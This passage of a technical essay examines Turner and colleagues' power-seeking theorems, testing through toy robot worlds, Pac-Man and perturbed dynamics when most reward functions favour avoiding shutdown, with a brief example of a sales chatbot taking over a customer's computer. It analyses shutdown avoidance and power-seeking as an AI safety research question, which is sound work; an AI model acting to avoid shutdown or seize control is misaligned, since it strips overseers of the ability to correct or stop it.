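Dreamland's ten states counted as ten options only because the modeller listed them separately. The permutations in the theorems act on whatever states the modeller lists, so a longer or shorter list can create or destroy a match even if nothing in the world has changed.

In the robot's world, the symmetry can depend on whether the modeller counts the dock as a separate state. Suppose the dock is the moment in which the robot powers down. If that moment is a state, shutting down takes as many steps as entering a room, so the match is exact at every discount rate. Treating it as part of *off* gives the world without the dock, where the match fails at every rate below γ = 1. Recording less about the rooms has a larger effect. If the model replaces room A and room B with a single state called "in a room", each direction leads to one ending,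 and the majority in favour of going right becomes an even split.

### A record of every action

Ofer, the forum commenter who objected to the treatment of reversible actions, turned this into a general argument, which Turner quotes in *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*. Ofer imagines a student who writes about every action in a blog that no one reads and that influences nothing. If the modeller includes the blog's contents in the state, two different sequences of actions can never lead to the same state, because they leave different blogs behind. The state graph becomes a tree with the same number of branches at every point. Ofer concludes that if rewards are independent and identically distributed over the tree's states, all states have equal POWER.

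We can check this in the robot's small world. The robot has two actions, left and right, in every state. At the dock both actions lead to *off*, while at the hall left leads to room A and right to room B. We then add a record of the robot's first two actions to the state description. After those two actions, the state no longer changes.

| Actions | Ending without the record | Ending with the record |
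|---|---|---|
| left, left | off | off, "left, left" |
| left, right | off | off, "left, right" |
| right, left | room A | room A, "right, left" |
| right, right | room B | room B, "right, right" |

Without the record, the dock leads to one ending and the hall leads to two. If rewards are independent and uniform, the dock's POWER is 1/2 and the hall's is 2/3. With the record, each leads to two endings and has a POWER of 2/3. The probability that going right is optimal was 2/3 for a farsighted robot without the record. With the record, it is 1/2 at every discount rate.

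In a finite tree, POWER is equal among states that the agent reaches after the same number of steps, but not necessarily among all states. The four endings have a POWER of 1/2, less than the dock and the hall, because the robot has no choices left when it reaches them. This difference doesn't weaken Ofer's argument, since the robot's first decision is between two states at the same level.

Here the record adds a symmetry rather than destroying one. A single involution now swaps the dock with the hall and each version of *off* with a room, so the options on the left and right are copies of each other. Every orbit therefore splits evenly, as in the example of the pole on the cart.

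### Turner's reply

Turner agrees that a modeller can unroll any MDP into such a tree, and that most reward functions over the tree's states favour no particular action. His reply concerns what happens to the original reward functions when the modeller adds the record.

Each reward function for the original world can be carried over to the larger one by giving a state the same reward whatever the record says. A robot that follows a given course then earns the same reward as before. So if we draw a reward function for the original world and carry it over, every action has the same probability of being optimal in both worlds, and the tendency to avoid shutdown persists. But in the larger world these reward functions are a special class, which in the robot's case consists of those that give both versions of *off* the same reward. A uniform draw over the states of the larger world almost never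 produces one, because it gives the two versions independent rewards.

Turner also explains why the tendency should vanish for the other reward functions. Once the state contains the record, a reward function can favour any sequence of actions by giving 1 if the record begins with that sequence and 0 otherwise. Rohin Shah, a co-author of the power-seeking paper, had pointed out that every behaviour is optimal for some objective of this kind, even a robot's constant twitching. Rewards on ordinary states are less flexible. Turner challenged Ofer to write a reward function on ordinary states in Pac-Man that makes the player start by circling the level anticlockwise. Such functions exist, but they seem harder to specify.

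The reply holds for the robot. If both versions of *off* have equal rewards, the two-thirds majority for going right returns, as it did in Dreamland when all the dream states had the same reward. The dock's POWER falls back to 1/2, and the hall's stays at 2/3.

But the theorem does not give this result when applied to the larger world. Take a reward of 10 for *off*, 5 for room A and 0 for room B. With the record, the four endings have rewards of 10, 10, 5 and 0. Swapping the rewards of *off* and room A in the original world changes these to 5, 5, 10 and 0. No relabelling of the four endings can do that, because 5 now appears twice instead of 10. The orbit of 10, 10, 5 and 0 contains twelve arrangements. For a robot that maximises only long-run average reward, two favour left, two favour right and eight are ties. The two that favour left are the only ones that ignore the record. We get the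 two-thirds majority only by collecting the reward functions that ignore the record from several orbits, which requires knowing which part of the state is the record.

Ofer still objected. He argued that a record can be a tiny part of a large environment, so if adding it changes what most objectives favour, the way of counting them is flawed. He proposed weighting reward functions by how likely anyone is to build a system that pursues them, which would probably give more weight to simple ones. Few of the reward functions that depend on the record are simple. For example, an arbitrary one that depends on 20 two-way choices needs a separate value for each of about a million sequences.

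Turner answered that many reward functions that use the record are still easy to state, such as one that gives a reward of 1 if the first action was left. He also expects the goals people actually give agents to be structured enough for the tendency to appear, perhaps because of a preference for simplicity. He noted that POWER can be defined using whatever distribution one thinks is right.

The two agree on the mathematics. Arbitrary rewards over states that include the record produce no tendency, and rewards that ignore the record produce the original one. Both also expect real goals to resemble the second kind. They disagree about whether instrumental convergence "disappears" when the record is added, but this is mostly a disagreement about what the phrase should mean. I think Ofer has the stronger argument on one point. The orbit count was meant to avoid any assumption about which goals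 are likely, but choosing a list of states is already such an assumption, because it determines which goals get counted.

### Cameras and complicated physics

Turner at first dismissed models with a useless log as "really weird modelling choices". Ofer replied that the log need not be artificial. If a security camera films the robot and the recording is part of the state, the recording has the same effect as the log. So does any state description detailed enough to reveal everything the agent has done, such as one that gives the location of every atom. In a deterministic world with reversible physics, two different states never merge into one, so if two actions have different immediate effects, some difference lasts for ever.

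Turner pointed out that an action log, oddly, keeps recording the agent's choices even after the agent has been blown up. A camera does not, because a destroyed robot does nothing for it to film.

Suppose the robot can move freely between room A and room B once it has gone right, and a camera films it for ten steps, after which the recording stays fixed. If the robot's first action is to go right, it then makes nine choices between two rooms, so there are 512 possible recordings. If it goes left, it shuts down, and there is only one. By Turner and Tadepalli's counting rule, goals over recordings that favour going right in the long run outnumber those that favour going left by at least 512 to 1. If the state contained only the robot's present position, the ratio would be at least 2 to 1. Filming what the robot does therefore strengthens the tendency for goals to favour going right, whereas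 a log that also records the choices the robot makes while off, which have no effect, removes it.

Turner found the same pattern in a more general setting. He calls the tendency strong for objectives defined over everything the agent has observed, moderate for rewards on single states, and nonexistent for objectives defined over everything the agent has observed and done. In one of his examples, an agent flips one pixel of an image at each step. If it flips the first pixel on its first step, it "dies" and the image stays frozen. With four pixels and ten steps, an agent that survives the first step can still produce more than 260,000 different sequences of images, while an agent that dies can produce only one.

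Ofer also answered the camera example, by imagining the robot in a sealed box where it can move but cannot influence anything outside. For practical purposes, the robot is dead. Yet if the state includes every atom in the box, each movement still leads to a different state, and the robot has as many futures as a free one. That seems right, and it matters for claims about resources or influence, because counting futures at the level of atoms would not distinguish a confined agent from a powerful one. The argument does not extend to a robot that is switched off and whose choices have no effect at all. Ofer said that it does not apply where the agent can lose its ability to influence the environment.

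This condition can matter a lot, as in Ofer's example of a chatbot that sells things to customers. The state is all the text written so far, including messages the chatbot sends after the customer has closed the browser window. The chatbot can then always keep writing, and every message leads to a new state, so POWER is the same in every state at a given step. If closing the window ended the episode, some messages would cut off the chatbot's later options and the tree would no longer be regular. Ofer objected that a chatbot rewarded for payments might still do best by writing something that took over the customer's computer. Turner replied that this was only one reward function, and that instrumental convergence, as he uses the term, requires most reward functions to favour such a takeover.

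### Many versions of "game over"

An action log multiplies the states on both sides of a choice. A modeller could also multiply only the states that follow shutdown. In Pac-Man, the ghost on the left leads to one "game over" state, but someone could claim that this is a vast number of different states that look alike to us. Dying would then lead to far more endings than surviving, and most reward functions would favour it.

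Turner used to think that this made the theorems depend on subjective choices. He explains in *MDPs are not subjective* why he changed his mind. A programmer who trains an agent has to choose a state encoding, which determines what the agent receives as input, and an action encoding, which determines what it can output. For example, the input might be a game screen, and the output might be a number from 1 to 10 that goes to the computer running the game. If the next screen depends only on the present screen and the latest action, the encodings and the rules of the game together fix the MDP. Whether there are five googolplex versions of "game over" is then a factual question about the encoding, which we can answer by checking whether a reward function could assign them different rewards. For Pac-Man, it could not.

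The same check works for Dreamland. Its states count separately if the agent's encoding separates them, and as one if it does not.

Another commenter objected that this only moves the subjectivity to the choice of encoding. Pac-Man could be encoded with three states, "start", "red ghost" and "live happily ever after", so that going right leads to no more endings than going left. The commenter thought practical needs would rule out the extremes, since a model with too few states leads to bad play and one with too many is unwieldy. Turner replied that he does not claim there is a single correct encoding. To predict what future agents will do, he would list the encodings that people might supply, decide which reward functions are likely for each, and apply the theorems. He added that the choice of encoding probably makes little difference in practice, but called this plausible and did not argue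 for it.

I suspect that how states are described matters. Many arcade games invite a player who has just died to enter three initials. If the final screen shows them, that one death leads to 26 × 26 × 26 = 17,576 different permanent endings. Suppose surviving leads to 1,000 others, none of which shows any initials. Goals that favour dying in the long run then outnumber goals that favour surviving by at least 17 to 1. If the programmer crops the initials from the image before the agent receives it, the death is a single ending, and goals that favour surviving outnumber the rest by at least 1,000 to 1. Turner is right that the number of endings is a fact about the agent and not about our imagination, but a programmer could change it for reasons that have nothing to do with shutdown.

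His answer also requires the agent's input to reveal the whole state. A camera image usually does not, because what happens next may depend on something behind a door. Turner thinks the same point holds for partially observable environments, but there the possible inputs are no longer the states that the theorems of Turner and colleagues permute.

### Rewards built from features

Designers reward things they can observe, such as a touchdown or a dot eaten by Pac-Man, rather than choosing a separate reward for each of the trillion states an encoding may distinguish. If we permute such a reward function over all the states of the game, nearly every result gives reward to an arbitrary set of states that follows no rule. So most members of an orbit may be goals that no designer could express.

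Turner later worked out what happens when the reward is a weighted sum of features,

$$R(s)=\boldsymbol\alpha\cdot\boldsymbol\phi(s),$$

where $\boldsymbol\phi(s)$ lists the features of state $s$ and $\boldsymbol\alpha$ gives a weight to each. He permutes the weights instead of the states.

In his first example, an agent leaves a start square and can settle on one of two squares to the left or three to the right. Both squares on the left carry a triangle, and those on the right carry circles and stars. If every square could have its own reward, this would match the earlier case of two permanent states against three, which favours going right by 3 to 2 when all five rewards differ. If the reward depends only on the shape, there are three weights to permute, and the triangle has the highest weight in a third of the arrangements. At least two thirds of the permuted weights then favour going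 right or are neutral. The features strengthen the tendency because they merge the two endings on the left into one.

When the match between states is already known, Turner gives a sufficient condition for it to carry over to features. Relabelling a state and then reading its features must give the same result as reading its features and then relabelling them. Formally, for a permutation $\sigma$ of the states, there must be a permutation matrix $P$ of the features such that $\boldsymbol\phi(\sigma(s))=P\boldsymbol\phi(s)$ for every state $s$. Swapping a triangle square with a star square meets this condition for those two squares, because swapping the labels "triangle" and "star" has the same effect. The condition fails if one triangle square is swapped with a circle and another with a star, because no relabelling can turn "triangle" into both. The corresponding change in rewards would also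 give the two triangle squares different rewards, which is impossible when rewards are set by weights on shapes.

His other examples use the agent's coordinates as features. In one, the agent starts at (0, 0). Going up leads to (0, 1), while going right lets it reach (1, 0), (2, 0) and (2, 1). Suppose the weights are −1 for the horizontal coordinate and 3 for the vertical one. The agent does best by going up, which yields 3. If we swap the weights, going up yields −1 and going right yields up to 6. Whenever going up is strictly best, swapping the weights makes going right strictly best, so going right is favoured or tied in at least half of each orbit of weights.

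A small change to the grid breaks this. Let the path on the left end at (−1, −1) and the path on the right at (1, 1), each after one intermediate square. As a graph, this world is symmetric, since we can swap each square on the left with its counterpart on the right. Permuting unrestricted rewards therefore gives an even split. But no reordering of coordinates turns (−1, −1) into (1, 1). In the long run, the agent should go right if the sum of the two weights is positive and left if it is negative, and swapping the weights doesn't change their sum. Each orbit of weights with a nonzero sum therefore lies entirely on one side, so neither direction has a majority in every orbit. Reversing the signs of the weights would exchange left and right, but that is not a permutation.

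Realistic reward functions can have the same problem. Turner considers an agent that plays the strategy game StarCraft II and receives a weighted sum of the resources it holds at the end. If any weight is positive, the agent has a reason to survive and gather that resource. If all the weights are negative, it does best to hold nothing, and losing the game doesn't matter. Permuting the weights never turns one case into the other. Turner still expects power-seeking here because designers tend to choose positive weights, but the game's symmetries can't establish that tendency.

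He concludes that, in general, a majority among the goals people might plausibly specify requires the relevant permutations to turn plausible goals into other plausible goals. He thinks our ways of specifying objectives are flexible enough for this to hold where it matters, but he doesn't survey actual reward functions to support that view. The features can also be too coarse. If the only ones are "running" and "off", there are two weights and one ending for each, so a majority that might have been 1,000 to 1 over separate states becomes an even split.

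## What happens when the dynamics change slightly?

After a modeller has chosen a list of states, an exact match still depends on the transition probabilities, and nobody knows those exactly for a real environment. Turner and colleagues state their theorems for random as well as deterministic dynamics, but a relabelling only moves probabilities from one state to another, so it cannot match a probability of 0.75 with one of 0.76.

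### A number that occurs only once

*From single choice to successive choices*, an essay that extends the theorems from one decision to several in a row, summarised them as saying that if one action leaves more "options" than another, most of each orbit favours it. Ofer replied in a comment that having more options is not enough. Suppose the first action leads to more options, and the second causes immediate death with probability 0.7515746, a number that appears in no transition following the first action. Then no suitable involution exists. Ofer concluded that the theorems "almost never apply in stochastic environments".

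The example is correct about the theorems' condition, but it doesn't show what happens to the tendency. In one version of the robot's world, going left leads to *off* with probability 0.7515746 and otherwise to a yard, where the robot stays for ever. Going right still leads through the hall to room A or room B. At γ = 1, going left earns a weighted average of the rewards of *off* and the yard, while going right earns the better of the two rooms' rewards. With independent uniform rewards, going right is optimal with probability 0.70, which is higher than the 2/3 when going left always leads to *off*.

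The majority result also still holds in every orbit. If going left is strictly better, then either *off* or the yard has a higher reward than both rooms. Swapping the rewards of *off* and room A, and those of the yard and room B, lets the robot reach the highest of the four rewards by going right, while going left gives it a gamble between two lower ones. So each reward function that strictly favours left has a partner that strictly favours right, even though the two sets of options do not match. The proof uses only the fact that a gamble is never better than the better of its two outcomes.

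Ofer's other example puts the randomness on the side with more options. In the original Pac-Man, as Ofer describes it, the ghosts move at random only while they are blue, and blue ghosts cannot kill the player. Ofer imagined a version in which at least one ghost always moves at random. Dying immediately still leads to one particular final screen with certainty, but a player who survives can no longer be certain of reaching any particular one, because the screen shows where the ghosts are. The RSD for dying immediately has a 1 in one entry and 0 in the rest. No RSD on the other side has that form, so Corollary 6.14 does not apply.

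Randomness in the dynamics can weaken the conclusion itself. Suppose a surviving player can choose among 1,000 plans, and each plan leads at random to one of its own 100 equally likely screens. If each screen's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, a plan's average reward is usually close to 1/2, and the best of the 1,000 plans averages about 0.59. Surviving is then optimal with a probability of about 0.59. If each plan led to one certain screen, that probability would be 0.999.

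The result is worse in some orbits. If 80% of the screens have a reward of 1 and the rest have a reward of 0, immediate death gives a reward of 1 in 80% of the arrangements, while almost no arrangement has a plan whose 100 screens all have a reward of 1. Nearly 80% of this orbit therefore favours dying at once. These numbers are invented, so they don't show how much control a player would have over the end of a real game with a random ghost, but they do show that Ofer's objection can apply beyond what the proof covers.

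Ofer also asked for an environment where every transition is random and the main claim still applies. One example adds a lamp to the robot's world. The lamp comes on with probability 1/2 at every step, wherever the robot is and even when the robot is off, and the state records whether the lamp is on. *Off*, room A and room B each become a pair of states, and a robot that stays in one of them spends half its time in each state of the pair. Swapping one pair with another therefore gives an exact match, and Theorem 6.13 applies. But if the lamp comes on with probability 0.51 while the robot is off, the *off* pair no longer matches the other two.

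### Almost symmetric, almost obeyed

A lamp seems unlikely to make much difference to shutdown. In a reply to Ofer, someone who appears to be Turner argues more generally that environments that "almost" have the right symmetries should also "almost" obey the theorems. The argument is only a sketch. For rewards drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1, the probability that an action is optimal should vary continuously with the available visit distributions, so a slight mismatch should change it only slightly. If the probability was extremely high before the change, it will still be extremely high afterwards, so most orbits will still have to agree.

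To test this, suppose a small fault in the hall makes the robot slip into the other room with probability 0.01 whenever it heads for one. At γ = 1, going right then earns 99% of the better room's reward plus 1% of the worse room's. With independent uniform rewards, the probability that going right is optimal falls from 0.667 to 0.663, a small change, as the reply predicts.

The orbit count behaves differently. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 0.995 and 0 to *off* and the two rooms. Without the slip, four of them favour going right.

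| Off | Room A | Room B | Best without the slip | Best with the slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.995 | 0 | left | left |
| 1 | 0 | 0.995 | left | left |
| 0.995 | 1 | 0 | right | left |
| 0.995 | 0 | 1 | right | left |
| 0 | 1 | 0.995 | right | right |
| 0 | 0.995 | 1 | right | right |

The slip reverses the count because going right for a reward of 1 now yields only 0.99 on average, less than the certain 0.995 from *off*. The count reverses whenever the middle reward lies in the top 1% of the range from the lowest to the highest. For three independent uniform rewards, this has a 1% chance of happening.

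A full orbit also permutes the rewards of the junction and the hall, so it mixes ten such sets of three. All ten can fail together. With rewards of 1, 0.9999, 0.998, 0.95 and 0, 80 of the 120 permutations favour going right when there is no slip, but 80 favour going left when the slip is 10%. A smaller slip causes the same reversal if the top rewards are closer together. So for any nonzero slip, some orbit reverses, and the claim no longer holds for every orbit.

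The last step of the reply, from a high probability to most orbits, is valid because the probability is assumed to be extremely high. If shutdown is optimal with probability $p$ under the uniform distribution, then $p$ is the average over orbits of the share of members that favour shutdown. Orbits in which that share is at least one half therefore have a combined probability of at most $2p$. If $p$ is 0.001, at most one draw in 500 lands in such an orbit. If $p$ is 1/3, as in the robot's world, the limit is two thirds, so most draws could still land in such orbits.

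How steeply the probability changes also depends on how much the two actions differ. If they lead to nearly the same future, neither is much better than the other for any goal, so a slight change in the dynamics can reverse their order for a large share of goals. For near-symmetry to be enough, the change therefore has to be small compared with the difference in value between the two actions.

### A bound for discounted agents

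When γ is below 1, there is a standard bound on how much a small change in the dynamics can alter any policy's value. Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1 and, for each state and action, the absolute differences between the old and new transition probabilities sum to at most ε. For example, if an action used to succeed 99% of the time and now succeeds 98.95% of the time, and failure always leads to the same other state, the sum is 0.001.

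A total of ε means that at most ε/2 of the probability has moved. Moving all the probability from the best possible future to the worst would cost $1/(1-\gamma)$, the difference between earning 1 for ever and earning 0 for ever. The change therefore costs at most $\gamma\varepsilon/(2(1-\gamma))$ at each step, where the extra γ appears because the altered future begins one step later. Adding this up over all steps, with discounting, multiplies it by another $1/(1-\gamma)$. If values are then rescaled by $1-\gamma$, so that they run from 0 to 1, the new value of any policy differs from the old one by at most

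$$\delta=\frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon}{2(1-\gamma)}.$$

Reinforcement learning researchers call results of this type simulation lemmas. For ε = 0.001, δ is 0.0045 at γ = 0.9, about 0.05 at γ = 0.99, and about 0.5 at γ = 0.999, where the limit is half the range of values.

The two doors described earlier jam on 1.0% and 1.1% of attempts. A model in which both jam on 1.05% is symmetric and differs from each real door by ε = 0.001. At γ = 0.99, the bound allows a change of up to 0.05 in rescaled value. But a jam only delays the robot by one step, so for a robot that goes through its door once, the true change is at most about 0.000005.

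The bound also has to cover much worse changes of the same size. If the 0.05% were the chance of permanent shutdown at every step, a robot resting in a room with a reward of 1 could lose 0.047, nearly the whole permitted amount. The size of ε alone is therefore a poor predictor of the damage, which also depends on whether the robot can recover from the event and how often it runs the risk.

To extend the bound to orbits, we compare the best rescaled values after two actions and call the difference the better action's lead. In a world with the exact symmetry, if left leads by 0.3 under some reward function, right leads by at least 0.3 under the swapped one, because each option on the left has a counterpart on the right that now earns the same reward. The rest of the argument is a short derivation, not a published theorem.

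Suppose that in the changed world some reward function favours left by more than 4δ.

- Going back to the symmetric world changes each of the two best values by at most δ, so left still leads there by more than 2δ.
- After the swap, right leads by more than 2δ in the symmetric world.
- Returning to the changed world takes away at most 2δ, so right is still ahead.

No two reward functions have the same swapped partner, so in every orbit, the members that favour the option-poor action by more than 4δ cannot outnumber those that favour the other action. This is what remains of the theorem when the dynamics change slightly. It does not constrain members that favour an action by 4δ or less, and the reversed orbits in the slip example consist entirely of such members.

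How much this guarantees depends heavily on γ. With ε = 0.001, the threshold 4δ is about 0.02 at γ = 0.9 and about 0.2 at γ = 0.99. At γ = 0.999 it is about 2, so the result never applies, because no lead can exceed 1. The result can apply only if ε is smaller than roughly half of 1 − γ. For an agent that looks 1,000 steps ahead, this means the model's transition probabilities must be right to within about 0.0005 in total for every action. That accuracy would be hard to achieve in a model of an office, and harder in a model of an economy.

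The same bound makes Turner's continuity argument quantitative. In the robot's original world, with its dock, going right is optimal with probability about 2/3 at γ = 0.99 under independent uniform rewards. A change in the dynamics can reverse which option is better for a goal only if the better option leads by at most 2δ, or about 0.1 for ε = 0.001. Going right leads by no more than this for about a tenth of all goals. Even if the change reversed the result for all of them, going right would still be optimal with probability at least 0.56.

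### Losing one step

The world without the dock, where *off* is one step closer than the rooms, shows the same contrast between a distribution and an orbit. The probability that going right is better, 1/2 + γ/6, can be derived as follows. The robot collects the junction's reward either way, so it can be ignored. After rescaling, going left is worth the reward of *off*, and going right is worth 1 − γ times the hall's reward plus γ times the better room's. If the reward of *off* is uniform between 0 and 1, the chance that it falls below any given number in that range is that number. So the probability that going right is better equals its average worth, which is (1 − γ)/2 + 2γ/3, or 1/2 + γ/6.

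The earlier orbit with a majority for shutdown relied on a repeated reward of 0, but repeated rewards are not necessary. Another example assigns the rewards 0, 0.95, 0.998, 0.999 and 1 to the five states in every possible order. At γ = 0.9, going left is better when the reward of *off* exceeds 0.1 times the hall's reward plus 0.9 times the better room's. For each possible reward of *off*, there are 24 ways to arrange the other four rewards.

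| Reward of *off* | Arrangements that favour left | When going right is better |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | never |
| 0.999 | 20 | 1 is in a room and 0.998 in the hall |
| 0.998 | 16 | 1 is in a room and 0.999 in the hall, or the reverse |
| 0.95 | 6 | the hall's reward is not 0 |
| 0 | 0 | always |

In the second row, for example, a room with 1 and a hall with 0.998 make going right worth 0.9998, which is more than the 0.999 from shutting down. If the hall has 0.95 instead, going right is worth only 0.995, so shutting down is better. Across the whole table, shutdown is better in 66 arrangements and worse in 54, with no ties.

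These 66 goals favour going left by at most 0.1, whereas leads for going right reach 0.9. Averaged over all 120 arrangements, going right is worth 0.97 and going left 0.79. The theorems give equal weight to a goal that barely favours shutdown and one that strongly opposes it, so a single missing step can overturn the count. POWER averages values, so a small lead adds little to it, and by that measure the hall keeps a clear advantage over *off* in this orbit.

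### Shutdown that is not quite permanent

As γ approaches 1, the bound δ grows without limit for any fixed ε. This is not just a weakness of the proof, as we can see from the example of an average-optimal agent in the same world, again with independent uniform rewards.

Suppose that someone may switch the robot back on, so that at each step in *off* it returns to the junction with a tiny probability $p$. A robot that is off will then eventually reach the junction, where it can choose to settle in room A or room B, or keep going back to *off* and spend nearly all of its time there. At γ = 1 the length of the wait does not matter, so the robot can get the best of three rewards. This raises the POWER of *off* from 1/2 to about 3/4, above the hall's 2/3. The size of $p$ hardly matters as long as it is not zero.

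Going right is still best for most goals, with a probability of about 2/3. A policy fixes one action for each state, so a robot that goes left at the junction does so again after every restart. Going left is therefore best only if *off* has the highest of the three rewards. Shutdown now works like the porch, but more slowly. It is the state with the most POWER, but under most goals the robot has no reason to visit it.

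Suppose instead that shutdown is permanent and that, at each step in room A or room B, the robot breaks down with probability $p$ and enters *off*. Every policy then ends in *off*, so every policy has the same long-run average reward. All states have a POWER of 1/2, and left and right are equally good for every goal. The orbit condition for "most" still holds, but only because left and right tie for every member of the orbit. Corollary 6.14 no longer applies, since *off* is the only permanent state left.

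Both changes can be arbitrarily small and still have their full effect at γ = 1. With γ below 1, the effect sets in gradually. The following values are for $p$ = 0.001, so a restart or breakdown takes 1,000 steps on average.

| γ | Horizon, 1/(1 − γ) | POWER of *off* with restarts | POWER of the hall with breakdowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 0.62 | 0.58 |
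| 0.9999 | 10,000 steps | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| 1 | unlimited | 0.75 | 0.50 |

What matters is how the average wait, $1/p$, compares with the agent's horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$. (In terms of ε, which counts probability both where it leaves and where it arrives, the wait is 2/ε.) If the wait is much longer than the horizon, a discounted agent can treat shutdown as permanent and the rooms as safe. If it is much shorter, the agent is already close to the values for γ = 1. For γ near 1, the POWER of *off* with restarts is roughly

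$$\frac12+\frac14\cdot\frac{p}{p+1-\gamma},$$

which overtakes the hall's 2/3 when $p$ exceeds about twice 1 − γ.

If a robot that acts once a second has a one-in-a-million chance of restarting at each step after shutdown, it will stay off for about twelve days on average. At γ = 0.99, its horizon is less than two minutes, so shutdown is effectively permanent. At γ = 0.9999999, its horizon is about four months, and *off* has a POWER of about 0.73.

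Lemma 5.3 does not rule out these jumps, because it holds the dynamics fixed while γ varies, and each column of the table does approach its last entry smoothly. The bound in the previous part gives continuity in the dynamics for a fixed γ below 1. Neither result covers the case where γ and the dynamics vary together. The POWER of *off* tends to 1/2 if $p$ goes to zero first, and to 3/4 if γ goes to 1 first.

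The breakdown example is less damaging to the theorems than it looks. At every discount rate below 1 in the table, going right remains optimal with a probability of about 2/3, because the robot can still spend time in the better room before it breaks down. As the horizon grows, the robot spends a smaller share of its discounted time in the room, so less is at stake, but the preference for going right does not change unless the agent ignores everything temporary, in which case it is indifferent.

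Mathematicians studied such jumps well before the power-seeking theorems. Konstantin Avrachenkov, Jerzy Filar and colleagues work on singularly perturbed MDPs, in which a small change in the transition probabilities alters which groups of states the system can remain in for ever. Even a tiny change can then make long-run averages jump. The slip in the hall doesn't cause such a jump, because the robot still ends in *off*, room A or room B and stays there, so its long-run average reward changes by no more than the probability of a slip.

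With a singular change, the best policy for the idealised world can be a bad one for the real world. Suppose room A has a reward of 1, room B 0.9 and *off* 0, and only room A carries a risk of breakdown. A robot that maximises its long-run average reward and believes room A is safe will stay there and average 0, when it could have averaged 0.9 in room B. But at γ = 0.99, room A remains the better choice as long as breakdowns happen less often than about once in 900 steps.

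## Can approximate similarity replace exact symmetry?

The 4δ result starts from a perfectly symmetric world and allows small changes to its probabilities. A modeller usually has only the irregular world, with no symmetric version to compare it with. A replacement for exact symmetry therefore has to measure how far the irregular world is from containing the match a theorem needs, using that world alone.

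Turner and colleagues asked for work on "almost similar" sets of RSDs in 2021, but nobody seems to have done it as of October 2026. Turner kept the exact definition of "contains a copy" in his thesis a year later, and Thorstad still gave the exact condition when he reviewed the theorems in June 2026. However, reinforcement learning researchers have spent two decades measuring how similar two states or two MDPs are, mostly to merge similar states and solve a smaller problem. Some of their methods might apply to almost similar sets of RSDs.

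### Comparing the options directly

The simplest measure compares two sets of options, $D'$ behind one action and $D$ behind another. We relabel the options in $D'$ with an involution $\phi$, find the closest option in $D$ for each, and note the largest gap. The distance is the smallest such gap that any involution can achieve:

$$\eta=\min_{\phi}\;\max_{\mathbf d'\in D'}\;\min_{\mathbf d\in D}\;\tfrac12\,\lVert \phi\mathbf d'-\mathbf d\rVert_1 .$$

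The last term is half the sum of the absolute differences between two vectors, which gives the share of time the two options spend in different states. The vectors can be RSDs, or visit distributions multiplied by 1 − γ. If η is zero, $D$ contains a copy of $D'$.

In the world where the robot sometimes slips in the hall, heading for room A leads to room A with probability 0.99 and to room B with probability 0.01. Shutdown has a single outcome with probability 1, so the mismatch η is 0.01. In the world without the dock, η is the share of time the robot spends in the hall, which is 0.09 at γ = 0.9 and about 0.01 at γ = 0.99.

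With rewards between 0 and 1, two options that differ by η in this sense differ by at most η in value. Suppose that some reward function favours $D'$ by more than 2η. After the swap, the best option in $D$ is worth at least as much as the best in $D'$ was before, less η. The best option in $D'$ is now worth at most what the best in $D$ was, plus η. So $D$ comes out ahead. In every orbit, then, the members that favour $D'$ by more than 2η cannot outnumber those that favour $D$. (This too is a short derivation and not a published theorem. If a symmetric world does exist nearby, η is at most 2δ, and the 4δ result follows.)

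Some mismatches disappear if we change the definition to let each relabelled option match a mixture of options in $D$. This doesn't weaken the argument, because a mixture is never worth more than the best option in it. The robot that alternates forever between two rooms then matches an even mixture of two of the ten rooms on the right, and η falls from 1/2 to zero. The same change removes the mismatch for the gamble with probability 0.7515746.

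Approximate similarity does not help with the office clock. If shutdown is a single state and a robot that stands still cycles through 24 hourly states, then unless the robot can stop the clock, no mixture spends more than 1/24 of its time in any one of them. The distance is therefore 23/24, and because no lead can exceed 1, the guarantee is vacuous.

The main drawback is the amount of computation an exhaustive search takes. Twenty states allow about 24 billion involutions, and with two actions per state there are about a million policies whose options have to be compared. But the guarantee holds for any involution if that involution's gap replaces η, so a modeller with a good guess does not need to find the best one.

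### Distances between states

Bisimulation metrics avoid listing policies by comparing states one step at a time. Two states are bisimilar if every action gives the same reward in both and leads with the same probabilities to states that are themselves bisimilar. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a paper first presented in 2004, objected that this relation is too fragile for models whose probabilities are estimates. They replaced it with a distance,

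$$d(s,s')=\max_a\left[c_R\,|r(s,a)-r(s',a)|+c_T\,W_d\big(P(s,a),P(s',a)\big)\right].$$

Here $r$ is the reward and $P(s,a)$ gives the probabilities of the next state. $W_d$ is the least total movement needed to turn one set of probabilities into the other, where each movement counts as the amount of probability moved times the distance between the two states. Because the definition of $d$ uses $d$ itself, the computation starts with every distance at zero and applies the formula repeatedly until the values converge. A natural choice of weights is $c_R=1-\gamma$ and $c_T=\gamma$.

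Suppose two states give the same immediate reward. The first leads to a room with probability 0.50 and the second leads there with probability 0.51. Otherwise, both lead to *off*. The room has a reward of 1 and *off* has a reward of 0. If the robot stays forever in whichever one it reaches, the room and *off* are at distance 1. At γ = 0.9, the two starting states are then at distance 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, whereas exact bisimulation would only class them as different.

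The main guarantee is that the optimal values of two states never differ by more than the distance between them. *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) states this result and credits it to the 2004 paper. With the weights above, the guarantee applies to values rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

Ferns and colleagues give a bound on computing time that grows, for each action and each round, as the fourth power of the number of states times the logarithm of that number. For 1,000 states, this product is about seven trillion. An accuracy of 0.01 takes 44 rounds at γ = 0.9 and 459 at γ = 0.99.

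A more basic problem for symmetry is that the formula compares each action only with the action of the same name. Suppose a reward lies behind the left door in one room and behind the right door in another. The rooms are mirror images and have equal optimal values, but at γ = 0.9 the distance between them can be 0.9. *Continuous MDP Homomorphisms and Homomorphic Policy Gradient* (2022) makes the general point that ordinary bisimulation metrics cannot represent an environment's symmetries.

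Taylor, Precup and Panangaden fixed this with a "lax" metric, which lets an action in one state match a different action in the other. The distance between the two rooms is then zero. *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (2019) explains that the lax distance still bounds the difference in optimal values and is never larger than the ordinary distance.

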